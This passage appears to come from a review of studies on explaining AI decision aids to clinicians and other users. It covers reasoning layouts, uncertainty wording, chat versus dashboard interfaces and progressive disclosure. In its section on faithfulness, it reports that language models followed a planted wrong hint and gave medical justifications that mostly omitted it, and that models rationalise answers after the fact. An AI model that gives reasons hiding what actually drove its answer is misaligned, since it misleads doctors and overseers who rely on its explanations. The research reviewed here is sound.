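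The comparison with the ranked list has a similar problem. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, warns that short answers and "unelaborated lists" can create misplaced confidence. But the lists in the experiment gave a reason for each diagnosis and were slightly longer than the step-by-step text. Their top diagnosis was also wrong more often, which is a simpler explanation for the radiologists' weaker results with the lists.

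### Are a language model's stated reasons the real ones?

To help a doctor find errors, step-by-step text should reflect what the answer depends on. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises two influential studies showing that it often doesn't. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalise answers after the fact on ordinary prompts without such features, at rates that vary widely between models.

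In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates are dated, but the methods are still useful.

In one test, researchers removed one step of the model's reasoning at a time and asked it for the answer again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. A reader who finds a mistake in one step therefore can't assume that the answer depends on that step. The steps whose removal made no difference weren't necessarily invented, since a model may recover a missing step from the question or the remaining steps.

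The researchers found clearer evidence of unfaithful reasoning in another test, where they added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models had answered 86–92% of the questions correctly without hints, but with the wrong hint, ChatGPT chose the suggested option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for these answers, and the other two almost never did. Following a user's hint may be reasonable, but a medical justification that omits the hint misleads the reader about where the answer came from. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking for advice could get the same diagnosis back with apparently independent reasons.

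In a third test, the example questions in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B. This had little effect, and the models did not start to favour B. Not every bias distorts a model's answers, so developers need to test for the ones that are likely in their setting.

A decision aid can also give unfaithful reasons for a correct answer, so checking its accuracy doesn't check its explanations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that Afolabi and colleagues' work is small and limited to multiple-choice questions, but *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies a similar method to clinical decision support. It deletes text from the question and checks whether the answer changes, and it warns that models can answer correctly while citing medical concepts that did not determine their answer.

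However, there is also evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other language models predict its answers to similar questions. Compared with predictions made without the explanations, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

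In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. Their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear relationship with size among commercial models, so making models larger may not be enough to solve the problem.

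*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Some of the 10% of answers that changed in Afolabi and colleagues' removal test might therefore have changed anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by running each version of a question several times.

These results suggest that a model's stated reasons provide some information about the model but are not reliable enough to settle an individual case. A more direct test is to change the input that the explanation cites and see whether the advice changes.

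### Can readers tell?

Readers mostly can't tell a faithful explanation from one that just sounds right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, 125 people with a high-school education judged whether an AI had correctly answered university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, with one of five displays.

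| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

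The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said this most often about one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, and least often about the reasoning written by the model that did produce it.

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that both full reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but with 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, that is about four decisions out of 100.

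The two-sided arguments look most promising because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 7 points, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size between groups this small. A larger experiment should test the format before designers adopt it.

Bad reasoning sometimes gave people a useful warning. They accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly when they found the full reasoning unhelpful, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they found it helpful. This resembles Kayser and colleagues' revealing cases, and it suggests that polishing an explanation could remove signs of errors that readers would otherwise notice. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies in explanations reduced reliance on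 wrong answers.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into chains of reasoning and found that participants often missed them and still reported high trust. The more participants agreed with and trusted the model, the fewer errors they found.

### Layouts that make reasoning easier to check

Readers might catch more errors if the reasoning were easier to follow. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 125 undergraduates in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026). Each student checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four layouts and had to identify the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

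The first layout was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, the third presented the steps as lines of simple code, and the fourth drew them as a graph with arrows between quantities. The last three layouts were interactive, and each kept the problem visible beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
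|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate on both measures with each interactive layout than with plain text, but the interactive layouts did not differ detectably in how many solutions students judged correctly. No two layouts differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report identical test statistics for the overall differences in accuracy, error location and time, and at least two of the three are probably mistakes.

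The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average with any layout. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the layouts make people suspicious of correct reasoning. Identifying the faulty step is a better measure because it takes more than general suspicion, and students scored 19 points higher on it with the graph than with plain text.

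In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 participants compare six ways of organising a language model's reasoning, using both correct and faulty examples. Participants did best with plain step-by-step text, identifying the faulty step 95.5% of the time and seeing errors in only 7.7% of correct examples. When the model stated a plan before carrying it out, they identified 57.1% of faulty steps and saw errors in 19.2% of correct examples. When it broke the problem into smaller questions, they identified 90.5% of faulty steps and saw errors in 20.8% of correct examples.

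But the format with a plan was the overall favourite, chosen by 26% of participants, compared with 22% each for plain steps and smaller questions. Participants most often picked smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. The gap in overall preference was only two people. In the error task, each person judged one example per format, so the gap in false alarms was only a few people.

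The two experiments tested different changes, which helps reconcile their results. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues added plans and subdivisions to the reasoning itself. Readers have to check those additions too, and may mistake an unfamiliar structure for an error. It therefore seems sensible to separate the steps and keep the facts of the case in view, but not to add reasoning for the sake of structure. Both experiments used puzzles with definite answers. Clinical reasoning could be harder to check in any layout, because a step may be debatable rather than wrong.

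### Captions for explanation charts

Language models can also describe a heat map or factor chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write captions for seven such displays, on subjects including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. They gave the model an image of each display and some background on the task. Each caption explained what the AI was for, how to read the display and what it showed in that case.

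The 128 participants, recruited online, saw every display with and without its caption. On five-point scales, captions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Captions increased felt understanding for all seven displays, and the increase was larger for people who seldom used explanation tools. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar.

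Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone read the charts more accurately or made better decisions. They acknowledge that the captions may have produced real understanding or only an illusion of it. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, because participants could not find out whether the predictions deserved more trust.

Some captions promoted the system as well as explaining it. GPT-5.6 Sol had been told to include "any relevant accuracy improvements", so the circuit-board caption cited the accuracy figures that Senoner and colleagues had reported for heat maps. Felt understanding rose most for this display, by 0.53 points. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after seeing those figures without understanding the heat map any better.

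A caption can also add errors by misdescribing the chart, which may itself misrepresent the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the chart and the background information, so it could not check the predictive model itself. Researchers could test captions by asking people which input mattered most, or by including a few captions that contradict their charts and counting how many readers notice.

### Do expressions of doubt reduce overreliance?

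Fluent text might do less harm if it expressed uncertainty. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model used first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though this did not eliminate overreliance. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

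*U-Lens* (2026) reviews further evidence that uncertainty expressed in words affects trust, reliance and agreement. But doubt can help people find and reject errors only if it appears more often beside wrong answers than right ones. Language models do not reliably meet this condition. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), earlier research found that models tend to hedge little, and that the confidence stated in their explanations averaged 94% regardless of the explanation's quality.

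A model's statement that it is uncertain may also not reflect its actual state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing a task's framing could change what models reported about their own state, even when their functional state stayed the same. Developers might do better to calculate uncertainty separately, for instance by checking how often the model gives the same answer on repeated runs, and then put the result into words.

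The effects of showing uncertainty also depend on the level of detail. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual words, for relations stated in the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking uncertainty in individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for relations or for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

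When uncertainty was shown for relations, people also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. Cited sources can also create a false sense of security. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one.

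## Is it better to question the system in conversation or to read a dashboard?

A written explanation is fixed, so a nurse who reads that a high lactate level raised a patient's sepsis score can't ask how much a lower level would have changed the score. A dashboard can show this if the nurse finds the right tab and knows how to use it, while a conversational interface lets the nurse type the question. Both usually use the same methods, such as SHAP and counterfactuals, so they differ mainly in how people reach an explanation and how they interpret it.

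### How a question becomes an explanation

The language model in a conversational interface usually translates the user's question into a command for other software, which works out the explanation. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system, in which a language model was trained to turn questions into a small command language. Its commands could change a patient's values, rank the inputs, find counterfactuals or list the kinds of case the predictive model tends to get wrong. The best version produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes predictions and 63.5% of those about loans.

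Newer systems give a general language model a list of available functions and let it choose, without special training. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe one for a model that predicts heart disease. An exchange works like this:

1. The user asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most.
2. The software sends the language model this question, part of the earlier conversation and descriptions of the 20 functions it can call.
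3. The language model chooses two functions, one that retrieves the prediction for patient 42 and one that computes that patient's SHAP values. It also writes a sentence telling the user what it is about to do.
4. The software runs both functions on the heart-disease model.
5. The software puts the results into a prewritten template, which the user sees next to the sentence and the list of functions.

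In many other systems, the language model also receives the results and writes the answer. It can then answer directly, for example by saying that blood pressure mattered most. But it can also misstate a figure, leave out an awkward one or add a medical reason that no explanation method produced.

In Barbu and colleagues' system, the language model is never given the results, so it can't alter them. The company that runs the language model also doesn't receive patient records unless the user types them in. But the language model can't pick out the main point of the results either. One participant complained of getting ranked tables after asking for the single most important factor.

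The language model can still call the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests, including some that called for no function at all. Each model handled between 72.0% and 89.8% of them correctly. When a request didn't specify a patient, some models silently used patient 0 or 1. The template would then show accurate results for the wrong person, and the user would have to notice the patient number in the list of functions to catch the error.

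### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chat

In the largest experiment on the two interfaces, both made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 details such as income and credit history. They decided on each applicant on their own, then saw the AI's prediction and decided again. The AI was right about seven of the ten.

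The study had five groups of about 61 people each. A control group saw only the prediction. The dashboard group could open five explanations from a menu: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, the steps of a decision tree, a chart of how one input affects predictions in general, and a tool for changing the applicant's details to see what the AI would predict.

Two groups got the same five explanations through a scripted chat, where they picked questions from buttons and lists. In one of these groups, the chat also brought up the three details that each participant had named as most important to their first decision. The last group could type any question into a chat run by GPT-4, which chose the explanation and described the result in words.

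| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with own criteria | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Correct switching | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct holding | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.059), and every group would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's predictions, which were right 70% of the time. All four interfaces significantly increased agreement with the AI and made people less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Only the plain scripted chat made people more likely than the control group to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and the overall test for that outcome (p = 0.026)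 missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125.

People who had first judged a loan correctly kept their answer against wrong advice only 11% of the time with the language-model chat, significantly less than the 29% with the dashboard. Chat users were also no more likely to change a wrong answer when the advice was correct. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so these averages rest on very few decisions per participant. The chat results are also more tentative because He and colleagues added the language-model chat as a follow-up that was not in their registered plan.

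According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the results section shows no significant advantage on either. People's ratings of their understanding of the system did not differ detectably between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. On the trust questionnaire, the only detectable effect was that people with a dashboard or scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did. Trust tended to be slightly lower with the language-model chat than with the other interfaces, even though its users overrelied on the AI the most.

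He and colleagues also tested understanding by comparing the three details people named as most important with the AI's SHAP ranking. The language-model group matched the ranking significantly less well than the other three groups with explanations. But participants were naming the details behind their own decisions, not the AI's, so a poor match doesn't necessarily mean poor understanding. Someone could know that the AI relied most on credit history and still think that income should matter more.

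He and colleagues suggest that people overrelied on the AI because both kinds of interface created an illusion of explanatory depth, a feeling of understanding how something works that tends to fade when a person has to explain it. In support, they found that people who gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and the usefulness of the explanations also overrelied more.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure the illusion. Naturally trusting people might both give higher ratings and accept more advice. Tiredness could also have contributed in the language-model group, which spent nearly twice as long on the study as the dashboard group. In a better test, people would rate their understanding and then predict the AI's output for new applicants, so that researchers could check whether the chat widened the gap between rated understanding and accuracy.

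A later paper, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), should not count as independent evidence. It appears to replicate these results with 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones, but apart from two accuracy averages, every average, standard deviation and test statistic in its reliance table is also in He and colleagues' table.

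### Five people and a heart-disease model

Barbu and colleagues compared their chat with a dashboard that offered the same explanations of the same heart-disease model. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers suggested they had used AI or taken part only for the money. The remaining five answered six questions with each interface, about different patients.

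Everyone correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one value, whichever interface they used. The interfaces differed most when people had to identify the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but all five using the dashboard named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed the general ranking next to the patient's own chart and didn't make clear which one applied.

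The chat caused a different confusion, about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe the predictive model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a small decision tree with 80% accuracy. A doctor who makes this mistake might judge the predictions by Gemini's reputation rather than by how well the decision tree predicts heart disease.

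Participants typically rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and perceived understanding. Ratings for trust and willingness to use the tool again were about equal. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same.

Five participants are too few to settle which interface is better. Even the clearest contrast, where four people did better with the chat and nobody did better with the dashboard, could easily be luck. If each of those four had been equally likely to do better with either interface, there would still have been a one in eight chance that all four did better with the same one. The participants also made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether either interface leads to better decisions. It is more useful for finding faults, such as the two confusions, that designers can fix without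 knowing exactly how common they are.

### Correcting a misread chart

A person who explains a chart can notice when the listener has misunderstood it. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, 2023), 120 people studied explanations of an image classifier, half in conversation with a human expert and half by reading alone. Only the people who talked with the expert improved in comprehension and trust. A chatbot that just looks up what the user asks for may not offer the same benefit, because it can answer a question based on a misreading without correcting the misreading.

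In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants correctly read what the explanations showed, but also drew conclusions the explanations didn't support. Four thought a negative bar on a factor chart showed which way the applicant should change that factor's value.

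All nine misread a set of curves that showed how the applicant's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same. They thought the input with the steepest curve had mattered most to the current score. A steep curve for on-time payments means that changing the payment rate would change the score a lot, but if the applicant's current rate is about average, that rate may have contributed almost nothing to the current score.

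A dashboard that showed all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to keep using the explanation they found most intuitive and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A plain chat didn't reliably help either. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer it.

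Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat guide that checks each question against notes on what the current explanation can and can't show. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the guide explains why and then presents one that can. For example, someone looking at a steep curve might ask which input mattered most. The guide would reply that the curve shows the effect of changing an input rather than its contribution to the current score, and would then add a factor chart.

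In an online experiment with 316 people, one group studied a factor chart or a set of curves with only a brief note on how to read it. Another used a restricted chat that pointed out what the display couldn't show but offered no alternative. The third used the full guide. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without any chat. Four could be answered from the display, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

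| Correct answers | No chat | Chat that only states limits | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Factor chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped significantly more on the unanswerable questions. People who used the guide also scored higher on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. The exact size of the gains is less certain. For example, the paper reports an overall accuracy of 49.3% for people who saw the factor chart without a chat, but its figures for the two types of question imply 44.3%.

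The experiment had no group with a plain chat, so the evidence that plain chat isn't enough comes only from the nine interviews. The experiment also can't show that correcting misreadings requires a conversation, since a printed list of common ones might work nearly as well, and the people without a chat spent about six minutes less on the study. Participants with a chat had to ask at least ten questions and averaged only 11 or 12, so they might not have used it much if given the choice.

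A guide for doctors would need to be more cautious. People in this experiment had to work out what the AI would predict, which is what a credit applicant needs to know if the AI's score determines the credit limit. A guide that sent a doctor from a factor chart to a counterfactual would correct one misreading, but it could encourage the doctor to treat the inputs instead of the disease unless it also warned against doing so.

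### The gist or the details

Chat designers also have to decide how much detail to include in answers. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared summaries that gave only the gist with summaries that kept specific details. Their chat summarised the user's own notes rather than explaining an AI's prediction, so the results apply only indirectly to explanations.

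In the main experiment, 54 people chose between two fictional options after revealing as many facts as they wanted. They lost 3 points for each fact and earned 50 for choosing the better option. People chose more accurately with a chat than without one, but the two kinds of summary did not differ detectably overall. The gist summary did better when the important facts came in random order, perhaps because people then found it harder to see how the facts fitted together. The gist summary also made people more confident in the information.

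Quan and Chin associate the gist with less unnecessary searching, but the evidence is very weak. With the gist, 44.4% of searches ended at about the right point, compared with 41.7% with the details (p = 0.88).

Both kinds of chat also led people to reveal more facts. By the published estimates, people lost about three times as many points by revealing the extra facts as they gained from better choices, not counting a bonus for identifying the most valuable facts. A chat can therefore improve people's choices and still not be worth the time it takes.

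### Asking, looking or both

Conversation makes it easier to get started. In Slack and colleagues' comparison with a dashboard, 82% of healthcare workers found the chat easier to use and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. They were answering factual questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. A chat suits questions like this because the user doesn't have to know which chart contains the answer, and the reply is about that patient.

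In a chat, the user has to know what to ask. Chan's participants bid less for an explanation when it had become more useful to them, and people who misjudge an explanation's value in this way are unlikely to ask the right question. A dashboard can show them the relevant chart without being asked. It also keeps the figures on screen for comparison, while a chat shows one answer at a time.

People seem to recognise this difference. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly computer science students, used a chat and a dashboard to look up and analyse simulated factory data. Twelve rated the chat more useful and two the dashboard. But when asked which they would use if they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard and the other two chose both. Some had repeated a question to the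 chat to see whether its answer changed.

Their caution about the chat fits with He and colleagues' results, but they may trust the dashboard too much. A dashboard has no persuasive voice, yet people in the loan experiment correctly held to their own judgment about half as often with the dashboard as with the prediction alone. The language-model chat made matters worse, but switching to a dashboard would not have solved the problem. People who can inspect the evidence won't necessarily look for reasons to reject the advice.

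Many users want both a chat and a dashboard. Half of Figliè and colleagues' participants chose both interfaces for complex tasks, and all three people whom Barbu and colleagues interviewed recommended combining them. One wanted a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another wanted charts inside the chat. Developers have built a diabetes risk tool that combines charts, chat and published evidence.

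None of these studies measured how well people decide with a chat and a dashboard together. Kayser and colleagues' doctors did better with text and a heat map together in some cases and worse in others, so designers can't assume that two displays will make up for each other's faults. A sensible version to test would keep the patient's own factor chart on screen and use the chat to find other explanations. It would show the results of those explanations unaltered, state what each one can't show, and make clear that the language model did not make the prediction. Researchers could repeat He and colleagues' experiment with this version as an additional group and with more than three wrong predictions, to see whether people keep more of their correct answers than with the dashboard alone.

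## How much should be shown at once, and does progressive disclosure help?

When designers have more to explain than fits comfortably on a screen, they have to decide what everyone sees and what appears only on request. For example, they might keep a factor chart in view and leave the other explanations to a chat. The usual advice is progressive disclosure, which means showing a summary first and more detail in steps or on request. Clinicians often ask for this in interviews, but few experiments have tested whether it gives people the benefits of detail without the effort.

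### From office software to AI explanations

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) traces the idea to early word processors and the Xerox Star, an office computer from the early 1980s. Their designers hid advanced controls so that new users would make fewer mistakes and learn the system faster.

*Progressive Disclosure*, by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, describes the best-known early test of the idea. In 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for one group of beginners. Anyone who chose a blocked function was told it was not available. These beginners learned to type a letter faster than beginners with the full program, and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. The other group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible. Apple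 included progressive disclosure in its interface guidelines in 1992, and chatbots now hide their reasoning behind the small triangle that Apple popularised.

Hiding a control is safer than hiding an explanation. A beginner can't misuse a hidden command, so hiding commands suited IBM's beginners, who needed protection from their own errors. People who use a decision aid also have to catch the software's errors, and hiding an explanation can make that harder. For example, a nurse who doesn't see that a sepsis alert depends on a faulty lactate reading is more likely to be misled by the alert.

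### Showing less in three ways

Suppose a sepsis model uses 20 inputs, and a designer doesn't want to confront nurses with 20 bars at once. There are three ways to show less:

- With details on request, the alert shows the three longest bars and a button that opens the other 17. The nurse decides whether to press it.
- With release in steps, the alert shows the risk score, then the three longest bars, then the rest. The nurse sees everything, in an order the designer has chosen.
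- With a short version, the alert shows the three longest bars and nothing more. The nurse has no way to see the others.

Progressive disclosure here means only showing details when the user asks for them or releasing information in steps. Nielsen uses the term only for details on request and calls a fixed sequence "staged disclosure."

Each design has a weakness. A nurse may never press the button for more detail, stepping through a sequence takes time even when the case is easy, and a short version may omit the input that would have exposed a mistake. Evidence for one design therefore isn't evidence for another. The IBM study tested a short version, since its beginners could not open the blocked functions, yet it is often cited in support of progressive disclosure.

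### A mood meter with and without its workings

Springer and Whittaker used the E-meter, a tool that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was, to study how people react to detail. As someone typed, the tool looked up each word in a list of 600 and added its weight to a running score, which moved a coloured gauge. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured the words by weight, from green for positive to red for negative. Both used the same model, which was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

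The researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open questions. The remaining 74 first watched animations of both versions, with filler text in Latin so they couldn't judge individual words. They expected the word-by-word display to be slightly more accurate (average ratings of 4.57 and 4.24, p = 0.022). They then wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience with each version, half of them starting with one and half with the other.

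After using both, 37 people preferred the gauge alone and 37 preferred the coloured words. Ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ detectably between the two either. A designer who relied on the animations would have concluded that people wanted the detail, but half of them no longer did after a few minutes of use.

Thirteen of those who chose the gauge alone said the coloured words distracted them. One would not have minded the colours if they could be turned off. Yet scores on the NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, did not differ detectably between the versions (p = 0.95). The colours may have annoyed some people but made the task easier for others, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

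Some people also preferred the gauge because it hid the tool's weaknesses. About a quarter of those who chose it believed that it considered the whole text, not just single words, although both versions only added up word weights. People who saw the coloured words noticed mistakes. One had used "isolated" to express the most negative thought in the text and could not accept that the tool marked it as unimportant.

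Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works, even though it hides possible errors. That may be acceptable for a mood meter, where the writer knows the right answer and nothing depends on the score. In a hospital, a display invites overreliance if it leads a nurse to believe the software has used the whole patient record when it has only added up a few values.

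### Asking how the rating came about

In the follow-up study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. Six saw the coloured words as they typed. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished writing, then pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to reveal the colours. Springer and Whittaker analysed the ten interviews they had on audio, looking for problems with the display. They did not compare how well the two groups did.

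Several students thought the tool coloured too many words and wanted to see only the emotionally strongest ones. Some also objected to correct colours. They thought "I" should be neutral, but the model gave it a slightly negative weight, which agrees with research linking frequent use of the word to low mood. Leaving "I" out of a summary would have made it more plausible to them but less faithful to the model.

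Four of the 12 students saw a contradiction between the gauge and the colours. They assumed that the gauge reflected the ratio of green words to red ones, so a negative rating for a mostly green text looked wrong. But one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, which one student worked out after more thought. Adding a layer of detail can therefore create confusion that the next layer has to clear up.

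After seeing the colours, one student asked whether clicking the button again would show more. The student wanted bullet points on why the tool worked as it did, and was disappointed that there was nothing more. This exchange led Springer and Whittaker to propose a design with several layers. The screen would start with the rating, and successive presses of the button would add a sentence on the method, the few most influential words, the remaining words, and finally details of the training data. For medical predictions, they suggest starting with a risk score and a sentence of explanation, followed by the main factors, similar patients, and a tool for changing a patient's values. They did not test either design.

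### Detail matters most when the output is surprising

Springer (2019), in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, then examined when detail improves people's opinion of the tool. Each of 41 people used only one version of the E-meter and rated how positive or negative their own text was. The difference between this rating and the tool's shows how far the tool was from the writer's own view. The table gives the accuracy ratings implied by Springer's published coefficients.

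| Difference between the writer's rating and the tool's | Rated accuracy, gauge only | Rated accuracy, with coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Seeing the colour-coded words made people more critical of the tool when it agreed with them and more forgiving when it didn't (interaction p = 0.022). People noticed individual words that the tool had misjudged when its overall rating was correct, but when the rating was wrong, they took the colours as reassurance that the tool was at least doing something sensible.

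Springer concludes that systems should offer detail when an output violates the user's expectations. This would improve users' opinion of the system, but it may not help them judge individual outputs. Writers can usually judge their own mood more accurately than a tool based on word weights, so when the two differed widely, the tool was usually wrong. The coloured words therefore made people more lenient towards errors. For an intensive care nurse, however, a surprising alert may be right. Detail that makes surprising outputs more acceptable would reduce underreliance when those outputs are right and increase overreliance when they are wrong.

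In another experiment, 53 people wrote two texts with the E-meter. The coloured words appeared three times during each text, and people had to dismiss them before they could continue writing. People looked at the words longest the first time, and most said then that the colours improved their understanding. They looked about 7% longer for each point of difference between their own rating and the tool's, or about 23% longer at the maximum difference of three points.

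This pattern fits fairly well with showing details on request, since people seem to want detail when a system is new and when it surprises them. But the colours appeared automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have clicked to see them. In Chan's lending experiment, more than half of the participants declined a free explanation that was one click away.

Springer also interviewed 17 university advisers about a tool that predicts whether a student will return the following autumn. Each student's page showed a low, moderate or high risk, and a "View Detail" link opened a selection of the model's 60 inputs. Before relying on the predictions, advisers wanted to look up a range of students they knew and check whether the tool got them right. The detail screen had some puzzling entries, such as a falling grade average listed as a positive influence. Because every adviser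 used the same layout, the interviews can't show whether putting the inputs behind a link worked better than showing them straight away.

### Summaries, details and layers compared

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested progressive disclosure more directly. The explanations described an AI system's training data, including how its developers collected the data and what they intended it for. The 32 participants assessed AI systems using summary or detailed explanations, with or without progressive disclosure. They then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

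Detailed explanations led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding than summaries did. They also increased cognitive load, but participants preferred them anyway. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the load. Its one clear benefit was that people felt they had learned more.

In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a workshop paper on the same study, Anik and Bunt (2026) add that load averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale even with detailed explanations. That left limited room for progressive disclosure to reduce it. With 32 participants, the study could also have missed a modest reduction.

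A project page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, contradicts the conference abstract and the workshop paper on two points. It says that detailed explanations with progressive disclosure caused about as much load as summaries, and that participants preferred the summaries. The abstract and the paper agree with each other, so they are the better guide.

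Layers might not make an explanation less tiring, because a person who opens every layer reads as much as before and has to click as well. Progressive disclosure saves effort mainly when people leave some layers closed, and then they decide without the information inside. Some people may still find the same material easier in smaller portions, which could be why participants felt they had learned more.

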